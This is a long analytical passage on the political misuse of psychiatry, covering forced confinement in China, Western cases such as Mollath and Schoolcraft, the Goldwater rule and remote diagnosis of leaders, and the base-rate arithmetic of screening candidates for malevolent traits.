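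Munro also answered that nearly all his evidence came from China's own professional literature. Its writers were addressing colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent political cases. Jia acknowledged in 1998 that practices similar to the Soviet ones had occurred "in certain parts of China". But Munro had not examined any patients and took no position on how many were ill. He thought only independent doctors with access to the hospitals could settle that question. He also accepted that most Chinese psychiatrists probably had no part in the abuse.

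Alan Stone, a Harvard professor of law and psychiatry who had examined General Grigorenko, thought that even reports of Soviet abuses were exaggerated. In *Psychiatrists on the Side of the Angels* (2002), he remarked that paranoid patients everywhere fear their own government, and that a hospital in Washington had a category of "White House cases". He agreed that Chinese police were forcing Falun Gong members into wards, but thought the police were improvising rather than using an organised system of forensic psychiatry. One hospital at first refused to admit a woman, then gave in to official pressure. A doctor told her family that she was not ill, but that the staff had to medicate her because the police had sent her.

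Stone told this story to defend the doctors, and it counts against the idea that they were applying a Soviet theory. But it is still troubling, because if police can confine a healthy woman through an ordinary hospital whose doctors know she is healthy, they don't need a loosely defined diagnosis.

### What the 2013 law required

China's Mental Health Law, adopted in 2012 and in force since 2013, made treatment voluntary as a rule. A hospital may admit someone by force only if a registered psychiatrist examines them in person and finds a severe disorder, and they have harmed, or may harm, themselves or others. Relatives, employers and police may ask for an assessment.

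Under China's revised Criminal Procedure Law, a judge may order psychiatric treatment only if the person has committed a violent act, was not criminally responsible because of mental illness, and remains dangerous. Before the revision, the police made this decision, according to *Forced Internment in Mental Health Institutions in China* (2019).

Neither law would have allowed a hospital to confine someone merely for writing letters, but both left gaps. Police can still place a violent suspect under "temporary protective measures" while he waits for the court, and the law sets no time limit. Patients whom doctors consider well can also find it hard to leave, because a guardian, usually a relative, often has the power to discharge them, according to Sixth Tone.

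### Ninety-nine people, mostly in ordinary wards

*Drugged and Detained* (Mou and Gardner, 2022), a report for the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, covers 144 confinements of 99 people in 109 hospitals in China between 2015 and 2021. Eighty of the 99 were petitioners, who use an old complaints procedure to seek redress from higher officials, often over seized land or police inaction. Only four of the confinements took place in an Ankang hospital. Police made the referral in 89 per cent of the 136 cases where the source of the referral was known, and nobody reported a judicial review.

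In two thirds of the 102 cases with information about evaluations, no psychiatrist had evaluated the person before admission. Even if psychiatrists did evaluate the person in all of the other 42 cases, almost half of the 144 admissions took place without an evaluation. The activist Lv Qianrong said doctors in Changzhou told him in 2018 that their tests showed no mental illness, but that the police had ordered them to admit him. He stayed for nine weeks.

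Hospitals are convenient for the police because a stay has no fixed end. Police can impose administrative detention without a trial, but only for 15 days, and a longer sentence requires evidence and a prosecutor. Detention centres also turn away people who are old or injured. When one refused Chen Bixiang, a petitioner whom police had beaten, they took her to the psychiatric ward of a military hospital, where she spent four months. In 49 of the cases the stay lasted a month or less, and police probably held some of these people only for the duration of a summit or an anniversary. But more than half of the victims spent over six months inside, and nine spent around ten years or more.

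The sample came mostly from interviews that a Chinese rights group, Civil Rights and Livelihood Watch, had published online, so it consists of people who got word out and whom activists believed. Mou and Gardner say they cannot judge any individual's mental health, though they found no sign of severe illness or violence in the material. The sample also cannot show a national total or a trend. Recorded cases fell after 2018, but recording them had also become riskier.

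Safeguard Defenders' conclusion that the legal reforms "have absolutely not worked" goes further than the evidence. Cases in which the law failed prove that it does not reliably prevent abuse, but they can't show how many people doctors or judges have refused to confine since 2013.

The BBC's *I had anti-government views so they treated me for schizophrenia* (2025) found 112 people on China's official judgments website who had tried between 2013 and 2024 to sue police, local governments or hospitals over forced treatment. About 40 per cent had complained about the authorities. Two of the 112 won. Through interviews and court documents, the BBC also confirmed that 59 people had been hospitalised after protests or complaints. The activist Song Zaimin's 2024 admission record lists talking a lot, speaking incoherently and criticising the Communist Party as reasons. When reporters posing as a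 patient's relatives telephoned five doctors, four confirmed police sent them patients, and one said the department had a type of admission called "troublemakers".

Other recent cases are harder to classify. Radio Free Asia's *Influencer locked up in psychiatric hospital, prompting social media outrage* (2025) describes the case of Li Yixue, a blogger who spent 56 days in hospital in 2022 after accusing an auxiliary police officer of sexual assault. The authorities detained her again in December 2024. Police cleared the officer and said that Li had attempted suicide in public four times. Outsiders cannot verify this claim, but if it is true, she may have met the law's test of danger to herself.

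In July 2026 a Wuhan man told reporters that he had spent 67 days in psychiatric hospitals. The case began with an unleashed dog in a lift and dozens of calls to the police, according to *武汉男子多次报警被强制送精神病院 两次送医67天引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 中华网. The portal's *向精神医生诉苦却被强制收治161天 女子司法鉴定难摘帽* (2026) describes the case of Pan Hongying of Chongqing, who told a sleep doctor that she sometimes did not want to live and later quarrelled with her partner over money for their child. A mental health centre held her twice, for a total of 161 days. A forensic assessment in 2025 found no evident disorder, but health officials refused to take her off the national register of people with severe mental disorders.

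That register held 6.988 million people at the end of 2023. The Beijing News (新京报) commentary *精神障碍患者管理机制，有必要更科学* (2026) describes it as a one-way street. People on it may be unable to get a driving licence, a civil service post or commercial insurance, and some have had to sue just to get a new diagnosis. A false diagnosis can therefore keep restricting someone long after she leaves hospital.

Neither the Wuhan man nor Pan was a dissident. Their cases suggest that local officials find psychiatric confinement an easy way to deal with anyone who is a nuisance, and that Chinese media can report this when the complaint is about something as minor as a dog. A group of citizen journalists recorded more than 200 reports of wrongful confinement by the authorities but had to stop in 2017, when police arrested its founder. Huang Xuetao, a lawyer who helped draft the Mental Health Law, told the BBC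 that such confinements had recently surged and blamed a weaker civil society and a lack of checks on power. In Radio Free Asia's *Chinese authorities still locking up critics in psychiatric facilities* (2022), the legal scholar Chen Guangcheng called even a well-drafted law "useless" without such checks.

### Walker, Schoolcraft and Mollath

Edwin Walker was a former American general and a segregationist. In September 1962 he joined a crowd at the University of Mississippi trying to stop James Meredith, a Black student, from enrolling. Two people died in the riot. Federal officers arrested Walker on charges that included insurrection, and the Justice Department, under Robert Kennedy, asked for a psychiatric examination of up to 90 days. Its evidence was a statement by a prison service psychiatrist who had read press reports and other documents but had never examined Walker. A judge agreed,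 and officers flew Walker to a federal prison hospital in Missouri.

Walker was released in less than a week. Thomas Szasz and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had no sympathy for his politics, protested his confinement, and his lawyers agreed to have him examined near his home in Dallas. The psychiatrist there found him fit for trial, and in January 1963 a grand jury declined to indict him. Courts routinely check whether defendants can stand trial, and Walker was accused of more than holding opinions, but the government had still confined a prominent opponent on the basis of a diagnosis made from newspapers.

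Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York police officer, secretly recorded his superiors pressing for arrest quotas and playing down reports of crime. He took his complaints to police investigators in October 2009. On October 31st he left work early, saying he felt ill. Senior officers followed him home, let themselves into his flat, declared him emotionally disturbed and had him taken to Jamaica Hospital in handcuffs. Doctors there treated his belief that his superiors were out to get him as a sign of paranoia.

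The hospital kept him for six days. New York law lets doctors hold a person they consider dangerous for up to 15 days in an emergency. A judge hears the case only on request, so no court reviewed his confinement before he left. A second recorder, which the officers had missed, captured the raid. The Village Voice published his recordings in 2010, and an internal police inquiry largely confirmed what he had said about crime reports. In 2015 the city paid him $600,000 to settle his lawsuit.

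The longest confinement was that of Gustl Mollath, of Nuremberg, Germany. He accused his wife, who worked for HypoVereinsbank, of helping clients move undeclared money to Switzerland. She accused him of beating and choking her. Prosecutors did not investigate the money, but they charged him with assault and later with slashing tyres. Mollath refused to talk to the court's psychiatrist, who concluded from the files and from observing him in hospital that he had a delusional system about illegal money. In August 2006 the court acquitted him on grounds of insanity and committed him indefinitely to a secure psychiatric hospital.

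The bank's own auditors had concluded in 2003 that all of Mollath's allegations that they could check were true. The bank kept their report internal until the press obtained it years later. A higher court ordered a new trial in August 2013 and freed Mollath after more than seven years. At the second trial, in 2014, the court found that he had assaulted his wife but acquitted him and saw no grounds for confinement. Nobody has shown that the Bavarian government ordered his detention. It resulted from a private accusation, a prosecutor who showed little interest in his allegations, and a psychiatrist who mistook a true claim for a delusion.

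| Case | Who referred | Who examined | Who reviewed | How fast | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2015–2021 sample | Mostly police | Often nobody | No court, as far as the victims reported | No deadline | Exiles and activists, at risk of arrest |
| Walker | Justice Department | A government psychiatrist on paper, then one in Dallas | Federal judge | Less than a week | Anyone |
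| Schoolcraft | His police superiors | Hospital psychiatrists | No court before release | Six days | Anyone, with his recordings |
| Mollath | Prosecutors and a criminal court | Court-appointed psychiatrists, partly from files | Courts, every year | Over seven years | Anyone, but the key audit stayed secret |

Democracies can also confine the wrong person without a special diagnosis. Unlike China, they had people outside the system who could publish the facts, and courts or hospitals that were free to reverse their decisions. Formal review helped less than one might expect. Schoolcraft was released without any, while German judges reviewed Mollath's confinement every year and kept renewing it. His refusal to accept that he was ill counted against him, much as it had for Soviet dissidents. In 2016 Germany tightened its rules, requiring stronger grounds for long confinements and more frequent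 opinions from outside experts.

These three men are also known because somebody eventually believed them. One was a general, one was a policeman who had tapes, and one had a bank audit that supported him. Most patients lack such advantages, so these cases are weak evidence of how often democracies make such mistakes.

### Schizophrenia at Ionia

In *The Protest Psychosis* (2010), the psychiatrist and historian Jonathan Metzl looked for a less visible kind of abuse in decades of records from Ionia State Hospital in Michigan, which held people whom courts considered criminally insane. Until the 1950s, its doctors diagnosed schizophrenia largely in white patients, many of them women, and tended to describe them as withdrawn and harmless. During the 1960s, the typical patient with schizophrenia became a Black man from Detroit whom staff described as hostile and dangerous.

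Metzl connects the change to the politics of the time. In 1968 the American diagnostic manual described paranoid schizophrenics as frequently "hostile and aggressive". The same year, two psychiatrists proposed a "protest psychosis" in Black men. They linked its symptoms, which included hostility to white people, to the Black Power movement. An assessor who had absorbed these ideas could easily mistake anger about segregation for illness.

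Records from one hospital cannot separate this effect from changes in policing, which may have sent more Black men from Detroit to Ionia regardless of what the hospital's doctors believed. Many of the patients were not activists, and some were certainly ill. Metzl does not allege a plot, and his explanation does not depend on one. He found the pattern only when he compared patients across several decades, long after Michigan had turned the hospital into a prison.

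## Diagnosing political leaders at a distance

In 1962 the American government had General Walker confined on the opinion of a psychiatrist who had only read about him. Two years later a magazine asked thousands of psychiatrists to judge a presidential candidate, also without examining him. A published diagnosis can lose a politician votes and damage his reputation, even though it doesn't put him in hospital. Supporters of tests for malevolence want the public to learn what would-be leaders are like, so it matters whether experts can tell the public without becoming partisans.

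### Fact magazine and Barry Goldwater

Ralph Ginzburg, who published the magazine Fact, and his editor Warren Boroson disliked the Republicans' choice of Senator Barry Goldwater as their candidate for president in July 1964. According to *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the libel case that followed, Boroson wrote to a union leader before doing any research that his article would trace Goldwater's temper to doubts about his masculinity. He then searched press cuttings for material. Fact repeated a report in Time magazine that Goldwater had sent live mice through the pneumatic tubes to the secretaries, but left out Time's report that he had given a new bicycle to an employee's son whose own had been stolen.

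The two men also sent a questionnaire to 12,356 psychiatrists, asking whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. In their covering letter, they mentioned "two nervous breakdowns", said that psychiatrists preferred his opponent, Lyndon Johnson, by ten to one, and asked whether Goldwater seemed "callous to the downtrodden and needy". Of the 2,417 who answered, 1,189 called him unfit, 657 called him fit, and 571 said they did not know enough. Fact advertised the 1,189, about half of those who answered and fewer than one in ten of those asked. Nearly three quarters of the replies were unsigned. Ginzburg edited all the replies he printed, cutting remarks in Goldwater's favour and adding sentences of his own.

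Goldwater lost the election and sued. As a candidate for high office, he had to prove that Fact had published falsehoods knowingly or recklessly. The jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. But the judges also wrote that in an age of nuclear weapons, knowledge of a candidate's mental stability was "not only relevant but indeed crucial" to voters. Ginzburg was unrepentant and began a similar poll about Johnson.

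### What the Goldwater rule forbids

The case embarrassed the American Psychiatric Association, which had warned Fact in advance that the survey would be worthless. In 1973 the association adopted what people now call the Goldwater rule. A member may discuss psychiatry in general, but may not offer a professional opinion on a public figure without examining that person and getting permission to speak.

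The rule binds only the association's members, who numbered 37,000 in 2017, but other bodies have taken similar positions. Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* reports that the American Medical Association tells doctors not to diagnose public figures they have not examined, and that a president of the American Psychological Association has told psychologists the same. Psychoanalysts are more permissive. In Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017), one psychoanalyst calls such statements "unprofessional and alarming but not an ethical violation". Even the psychiatrists' rule was weakly enforced, since Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2017 that the association had never penalised anyone for breaking it.

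In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump became president, the association's ethics committee said that a professional opinion included any comment on a person's emotions, behaviour or speech that draws on psychiatric training. The text of the rule stayed the same, MDedge reports. Under this reading, a psychiatrist who said on television that the president's speech was becoming disorganised would break the rule even without naming an illness. *A Professional Association's Complicity with Tyranny*, published in Bioethics Today, accuses the association of having "radically expanded" the rule to silence people who were not diagnosing anyone. Psychiatric News replies that the 1973 wording already referred to opinions and never mentioned diagnosis. The wording supports the association, but many psychiatrists had believed that they could speak freely if they avoided diagnoses, which the new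 reading ruled out.

### Why psychiatrists might stay silent

A psychiatrist who knows a politician only from television cannot ask him questions or find out whether a new medicine is making him drowsy. The psychiatrist also lacks the politician's consent, which *APA Reaffirms Support for Goldwater Rule* (American Psychiatric Association, 2017) treats as a separate requirement. In testimony quoted in *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (Martin-Joy, 2015), Goldwater said the article had left him unsure whether people who smiled at him in the street were being friendly or thinking "that man who is afraid of his masculinity".

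Psychiatric News also describes possible harms to patients. If psychiatrists talk on the news about people who never agreed to it, patients may doubt that their own secrets are safe. People with a real disorder may also suffer when commentators use its name as an insult.

The same article warns that, without the rule, psychiatrists would argue on opposite sides of an election. If each party had its own experts, voters could reasonably ignore them all, including any who were right about a dangerous candidate. The article also says psychiatrists' opinions are unlikely to sway many voters in such a polarised country. This is slightly at odds with its warnings of harm, but a diagnosis can humiliate a politician and discredit psychiatry even if it changes no votes.

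### Why they might speak

The psychologists Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam argue in *The Goldwater Rule* (2017) that the rule rests on "dubious scientific assumptions", especially too much faith in the clinical interview. Research has cast doubt on how much interviewers learn from unstructured conversations, in which they ask whatever occurs to them. Emory University's *Goldwater Rule 'gagging' psychiatrists no longer relevant, analysis finds* (2017) adds that interviewees try to make a good impression. Evidence about a senator can also come from decades of speeches, interviews and biographies, and from colleagues and relatives who know how he behaves off camera.

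This argument is especially strong for malevolence, because a charming and ruthless candidate may do best in an interview. But it applies only to a careful and fair-minded assessor. A long public record also gives a biased assessor more to choose from, as Boroson's treatment of the mice and the bicycle shows. Lilienfeld himself cautioned that even if a professional can make a reasonably valid diagnosis from a distance, that doesn't mean they should.

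Lilienfeld and his colleagues believe that experts sometimes have a "duty to inform" the public. Others go further and claim a duty to warn. They compare experts to therapists, whom many American courts expect to protect people threatened by a patient. Psychiatric News objects that therapists have this duty because they treat the patient, and commentators do not treat the president. That answers the legal analogy, but people can also have a moral duty to warn strangers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that a lung specialist could speak out if patients were dying after following a president's example on masks, whereas a psychiatrist with similar fears could not call the president's behaviour disordered. However, the lung specialist could criticise the example without discussing the president's health, just as a psychiatrist can condemn a threat of war without calling it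 a symptom.

Jerrold Post, who had profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, published a profile of Saddam Hussein in 1990 because he thought American policy was based on a misunderstanding of Saddam that could lead to deaths. According to Martin-Joy, Post claimed that the American Psychiatric Association considered this ethical, although it never wrote an exception into the Goldwater rule. A 2008 ethics opinion allows scholarly profiles of "historical figures" but does not define the term. *Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants* (Psychiatric News, 2017) reports that Post called the rule "a masterpiece of contradictions" at a debate. If psychiatrists may profile a foreign enemy but not their own president, the rule protects the leader whose character matters most to them as voters.

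### Bandy Lee and Yale

The best-known example of defying the rule is *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* (2017), in which 27 psychiatrists, psychologists and other professionals argued that Trump's mental state endangered the country. Its editor, Bandy Lee, was a forensic psychiatrist who taught at Yale. In January 2020 Lee wrote on Twitter that a "shared psychosis" had spread among nearly all of Trump's followers, and suggested that it explained Alan Dershowitz's choice of words. Dershowitz, a lawyer who defended Trump, complained to Yale. The university ended Lee's appointment that May and later cited repeated violations of the Goldwater rule, although Lee had left the association years earlier. A federal court dismissed her lawsuit against Yale in 2022.

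Her dismissal shows that an employer can give the rule a force the association never gave it, and can apply it to someone who is not a member. It probably discouraged other academics from speaking. But the tweet also shows the mission creep that defenders of the rule fear. Within three years, without any government or law involved, a warning about one very powerful man had grown into a psychiatric judgement on his lawyer and tens of millions of voters.

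### How far raters agree

If experts can judge a leader from afar, they should reach similar conclusions about the same leader. Joly and Hofmans (2023) tested this in *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?* In April 2018 they asked eleven Belgian journalists and academics who specialised in American politics to rate Trump on a 60-item personality questionnaire, and seven did. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Researchers usually require an alpha of at least 0.8, but accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

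Agreement among the seven was only 0.56 over the whole questionnaire. It was highest on agreeableness, at 0.71, and lowest on conscientiousness, at 0.31. Within agreeableness, they agreed closely about how antagonistic Trump was (0.82), but much less about whether he cared for others (0.40), which is more central to malevolence. Seven people are a small sample, and none of them was chosen for skill in assessing personality, but they are the kind of experts voters hear.

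Raters may also agree because they have the same politics. *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?* (Nai and Maier, 2021) compares ratings of Trump by 200 American scholars of elections and politics, collected after the 2018 midterm elections, with ratings by about 1,200 American voters and 201 Dutch students. The table shows how much higher left-leaning raters scored Trump than right-leaning raters did, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary).

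| Raters | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scholars, as published | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| American scholars, recalculated | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| American voters | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| Dutch students | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, the difference of 1.61 among voters means that the average left-leaning voter thought Trump more psychopathic than about 95 per cent of right-leaning voters did. Nai and Maier conclude that scholars are much less partisan than voters. But their published figures match a formula for two groups of equal size, and about 130 of the scholars leaned left while only 14 leaned right. The second row adjusts for this. In it, the scholars are about as divided as the voters over Trump's narcissism, but far less divided over the other two traits.

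The scholars broadly agreed that Trump was extreme, so they disagreed about narcissism less than it seems. Their narcissism ratings fell by only 0.05 points out of seven for each step to the right on an eleven-point scale of their own politics. However, only 14 scholars leaned right, which is too few to measure the effect of politics precisely.

The researchers Wright and Tomlinson argued in 2018 that experts were just reporting their own political preferences, according to PsyPost. They found that experts rated Trump as less conscientious and less agreeable than even Hillary Clinton's voters did. Nai and Maier reply that a bitterly divided electorate is a poor standard for judging the experts' ratings, and that Dutch students, who couldn't vote in American elections, rated Trump much as the experts did. Experts and students also largely agreed about Angela Merkel and two Dutch politicians.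 This agreement is good evidence that the experts were not just expressing loyalty to an American party, but weaker evidence that their ratings were right, because the students also leaned left and had never met Trump either.

Showing people more evidence may not change how they judge a leader's personality. For *Voter Perceptions of President Donald Trump's Personality Disorder Traits*, researchers randomly assigned 219 liberals and conservatives shortly after the 2016 election to watch flattering or unflattering campaign videos of Trump. The viewers' politics predicted how disordered they thought he was, but which video they watched did not.

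Yet Clinton and Trump voters both saw Trump as high in narcissism and psychopathy, which are among the traits that matter most here, although the two groups agreed only modestly overall (Campbell, Hyatt and colleagues, 2018, *Dr. Jekyll or Mr. Hyde?*). This counts against the argument that common knowledge of a leader's character would stop him. Many of Trump's voters apparently noticed these traits and voted for him anyway, perhaps because they considered them useful or thought the alternative worse.

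### Psychiatric labels in party politics

Politicians of all parties have used psychiatric language. In March 2025, five Republican senators in Minnesota introduced a bill to add "Trump derangement syndrome" to the state's legal definition of mental illness. They described it as a sudden paranoia in reaction to Trump's policies and presidencies. One symptom was an inability to tell ordinary policy disagreements from signs of mental illness in Trump's behaviour, so publicly arguing that Trump was mentally ill might itself have counted as a symptom. The bill did not become law, and many people took it for a joke, but the diagnosis it proposed depended on what a person thought of the government, as "delusions of reform" did in the Soviet Union.

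*(Don't) fear the bad leader* (2025), a review of research on bad leadership, reports that opponents of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar used psychiatric language to discredit him while he was challenging the government. It describes this as part of a wider habit of attacking rivals with "scientific-sounding labels", and also mentions the arguments over both candidates' mental fitness in the 2024 American election.

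Those arguments continued after the election. In June 2025 Trump ordered an inquiry into whether Joe Biden's aides had hidden his mental decline while he was president. That October, Republicans on a House committee said they considered some of Biden's official acts void, and asked a medical board to investigate his doctor. Biden said he had made the decisions himself. Voters have a legitimate interest in whether a president can do the job, but here one president was using the question to challenge his predecessor's acts.

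On 30 April 2026, 36 doctors and other specialists declared Trump mentally unfit and called for his lawful removal. *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, reproduces their statement. They acknowledged that they had not examined Trump and said that giving a formal diagnosis was not their role. Under the 2017 reading, these disclaimers would not excuse a member of the American Psychiatric Association, because the statement repeatedly offers a "professional opinion". The signatories said they included both Republicans and Democrats, but not how many of each. The offices of two Democratic senators had the statement entered in the Congressional Record.

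Some of the signs they listed are medical, such as disorganised speech and apparently falling asleep at public events. Others are harder to separate from politics, including "unexplained sudden changes of course in strategic matters" and threats against opponents. In MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026), Lee cites Trump's threat to destroy Iran as an outburst of "seemingly uncontrollable rage". It may have been, but a president might also make such a threat deliberately to frighten an enemy into concessions, and a distant observer has no good way to tell. Congress could judge the threat without knowing which it was, because it was alarming in either case.

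By November the medical and political arguments had become hard to tell apart. In *America's Presidential Psychiatric Emergency and the Closing Window*, Lee (2026) told the new Congress that Trump's mental health was the core problem behind all the country's other urgent problems, and called his choice of a chief of staff a possible "declaration of war against the American people". Later that month Raw Story's *Longtime Trump-watching psychologist makes dark warning* (2026) reported that the psychologist Vincent Greenwood had urged the vice president to invoke the 25th Amendment, which provides for replacing a president who cannot do the job. IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026) had explained that autumn that the Goldwater rule was still in force, but the rule does not apply to psychologists such as Greenwood.

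### A fairer test of the experts

None of these studies shows whether experts can predict what a leader will do. Nai and Maier cite a finding that American presidents with more grandiose narcissism faced more impeachment attempts and behaved unethically more often. But ratings of past presidents usually come from historians and biographers, who already know how each presidency turned out.

A better study would use politicians whom the raters do not recognise. Researchers could collect interviews, speeches and colleagues' accounts of several hundred mayors and regional ministers early in their careers, and remove names, parties and policies. Equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing experts would then rate each politician for callousness and the other dark traits. The researchers would publish their scales, cutoffs and predictions in advance so that they could not adjust them later. Ten years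 later, people who had not seen the ratings would record what each politician had provably done, such as taking bribes, bullying staff or giving unlawful orders against opponents.

The researchers could measure the experts' bias by telling only half of them which party each politician belonged to. If left-wing and right-wing experts agreed only when the parties were hidden, their public comments on famous leaders would deserve little trust, even if the experts were skilled. The researchers should also check whether the ratings predicted misconduct better than a list of earlier complaints and convictions. If not, voters could rely on the list instead of a diagnosis.

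Good results would still not fully justify diagnosing a sitting president, because no panel could rate one without knowing who it was. Most Americans, for example, would recognise Trump from a single paragraph.

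## How many people a test for rare traits would wrongly flag

Even experts who do not know a politician's party will make mistakes, and if the trait they are looking for is rare, most of the people they flag may be harmless. How many are harmless depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity is the share of malevolent people whom a test flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless people whom it clears.
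- The base rate is the share of the tested group who are malevolent.

Together they determine the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who really are malevolent:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the hypothetical republic's Fitness Board tests 10,000 people, 1 per cent of whom are malevolent, using a test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The Board flags 90 of the 100 malevolent people and 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless people, or 495. So 585 people fail, and only about 15 per cent of them are malevolent. A newspaper could truthfully call the test 95 per cent accurate, and many readers would wrongly conclude that anyone who failed it was almost certainly dangerous.

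| Base rate | Malevolent people flagged | Harmless people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | About 500 of 9,990 | Under 2% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 67% |

Some people suppose that about a tenth of leaders are malevolent. If so, two in three of the people the Board flagged would be malevolent, but it would still flag 450 harmless people.

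Raising the cutoff would reduce the false flags but miss more malevolent people. If the Board wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless people and caught 60 of the 100 malevolent ones, the PPV at a 1 per cent base rate would be 38 per cent. To catch 90 of the 100 and be right in nine flags out of ten, the Board could wrongly flag no more than ten of the 9,900 harmless people, which would require a specificity of 99.9 per cent.

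Combining several measures, as Clare Diane suggests, could greatly reduce the number of harmless people flagged, depending on how often the measures make the same mistakes. If the Board rejects only people who fail two equally good tests with unrelated errors, 81 malevolent people and about 25 harmless ones fail both. The PPV rises to 77 per cent, although 19 of the 100 malevolent people get through. But the errors may be related, because both assessors may read the same misleading case file or may have learned from the same manual to mistake bluntness for callousness. If half of the harmless people who failed the first test also failed the second, about 250 would fail both and the PPV would drop to about 25 per cent.

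### Errors that fall on one side

Now suppose the government and the opposition each put up 2,000 candidates, of whom 20 are malevolent. The test catches 18 of the 20 in each party. It correctly clears 95 per cent of the government's non-malevolent candidates but only 85 per cent of the opposition's, because the assessors find the opposition's manner more offensive.

The Board then flags 117 government candidates and 315 from the opposition, about 2.7 times as many. The difference is entirely due to harmless people being wrongly flagged, 99 in the government and 297 in the opposition. Although no assessor has lied, the government could use the totals as propaganda, claiming that an impartial scientific test had found its opponents nearly three times as likely to be psychopaths.

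### How rare psychopathy is

Real base rates are uncertain. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* combines 16 samples with 11,497 people and estimates that 4.5 per cent of adults are psychopaths, but the rates in individual samples range from 0 to 21 per cent. The average was 1.2 per cent in studies that used the psychopathy checklist or its shorter version, and 5.4 per cent in studies that used other instruments, mostly questionnaires. A flag from the Board's test would be correct about 18 per cent of the time at a base rate of 1.2 per cent, and about half the time at 5.4 per cent.

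The two kinds of instrument may not measure quite the same thing, a concern that *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, a 2025 review, also raises. The choice of cutoff also affects how many people are counted as psychopaths. Three of the questionnaire studies counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2 per cent of the people whose scores set that average will always qualify, even if none of them is a psychopath.

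*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to the same 682 people and found low rates under all of them. Because these definitions depended on how far people's traits lay from the sample's average, the study is better evidence that psychopathy is rare than of its exact rate.

The evidence that a tenth of leaders are psychopaths is thin. The 2021 review found a rate of 12.9 per cent in organisations, against 1.9 per cent in the wider community. But the organisational figure comes from three samples, totalling 668 people. They were American managers and executives, Australian purchasing professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom had low-level jobs. None of the samples consisted of politicians. With the margin of error, the rate could be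 anywhere from 3.2 to 24.7 per cent, so the PPV of the Board's test in such a group could be anywhere from 37 to 86 per cent.

### How far assessors agree

The Board's figures of 90 and 95 per cent are invented. Nobody knows the true figures for a test of malevolence, because researchers have no better test to check the psychopathy checklist against. But they can measure whether two assessors give the same person similar scores. They usually use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the people rated. It is 1 when assessors agree perfectly. Low agreement means that many scores must be wrong, though high agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since assessors may all make the same mistake.

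Researchers who use the checklist usually agree well with each other. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a 2025 study of Mexican prisoners, cites an agreement figure of 0.87 for research settings, but figures from 0.45 to 0.92 for psychologists using the checklist in their ordinary work.

One of the better results comes from Canada. *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised* (Ismail and Looman, 2018) compared two scores for each of 178 sex offenders. Staff at two institutions had given the scores independently, typically about two years apart. Agreement was 0.90, and the two scores were within three points of each other for 78 per cent of the men, although the largest gap was 15 points. Among the 96 men who scored at least 25 the first time, agreement was only 0.63. Agreement normally falls when researchers look only at people with similar scores, so the lower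 figure doesn't mean that staff were less careful with these men. It still matters, because a Board with a cutoff of 30 has to distinguish between people in this group.

Staff also agreed less about the callous and manipulative half of the checklist (0.78), which matters most in a test for leaders, than about the impulsive and antisocial half (0.90). They agreed least about pathological lying.

Courts get less consistent scores. *How reliable are Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores* found agreement of 0.59 in 102 Canadian legal cases where experts had reported at least two scores for the same person. Agreement was higher for sexual offences (0.66) than for other crimes (0.46).

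Defenders of the checklist think critics have chosen the worst results. *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020) combined 15 studies from outside research settings and found agreement between assessors of 0.70 overall, with 0.83 in Canada, 0.67 in Europe and 0.65 in the United States. Robert Hare, one of the paper's authors, created the checklist and receives royalties from its sale, but other researchers have found similar figures. Olver and colleagues also point out that training helps. Among 14 assessors in Texas, three of whom had no formal training, disagreement between assessors accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Among those with formal training, it accounted for only 20 per cent.

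These figures matter most to people near the cutoff. A test's typical error, called the standard error of measurement, is the spread of its scores (their standard deviation) multiplied by √(1 − agreement). The checklist's manual gives this error as 2.9 points. It would be 4.7 points with the agreement of 0.59 found in Canadian courts and a spread of about 7.4 points, as in Ismail and Looman's sample.

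Suppose Irena Vos, the opposition lawyer, would average 26 if many assessors scored her. With the measurement error given in the manual, she has about an 8 per cent chance of scoring 30 or more in any one assessment. With the larger error, the chance is about 20 per cent. A mild candidate who averages 10 has almost no chance of scoring that high in either case. Most of the harmless people the Board rejects would therefore be abrasive, boastful and combative, and opposition politicians may need some of these qualities.

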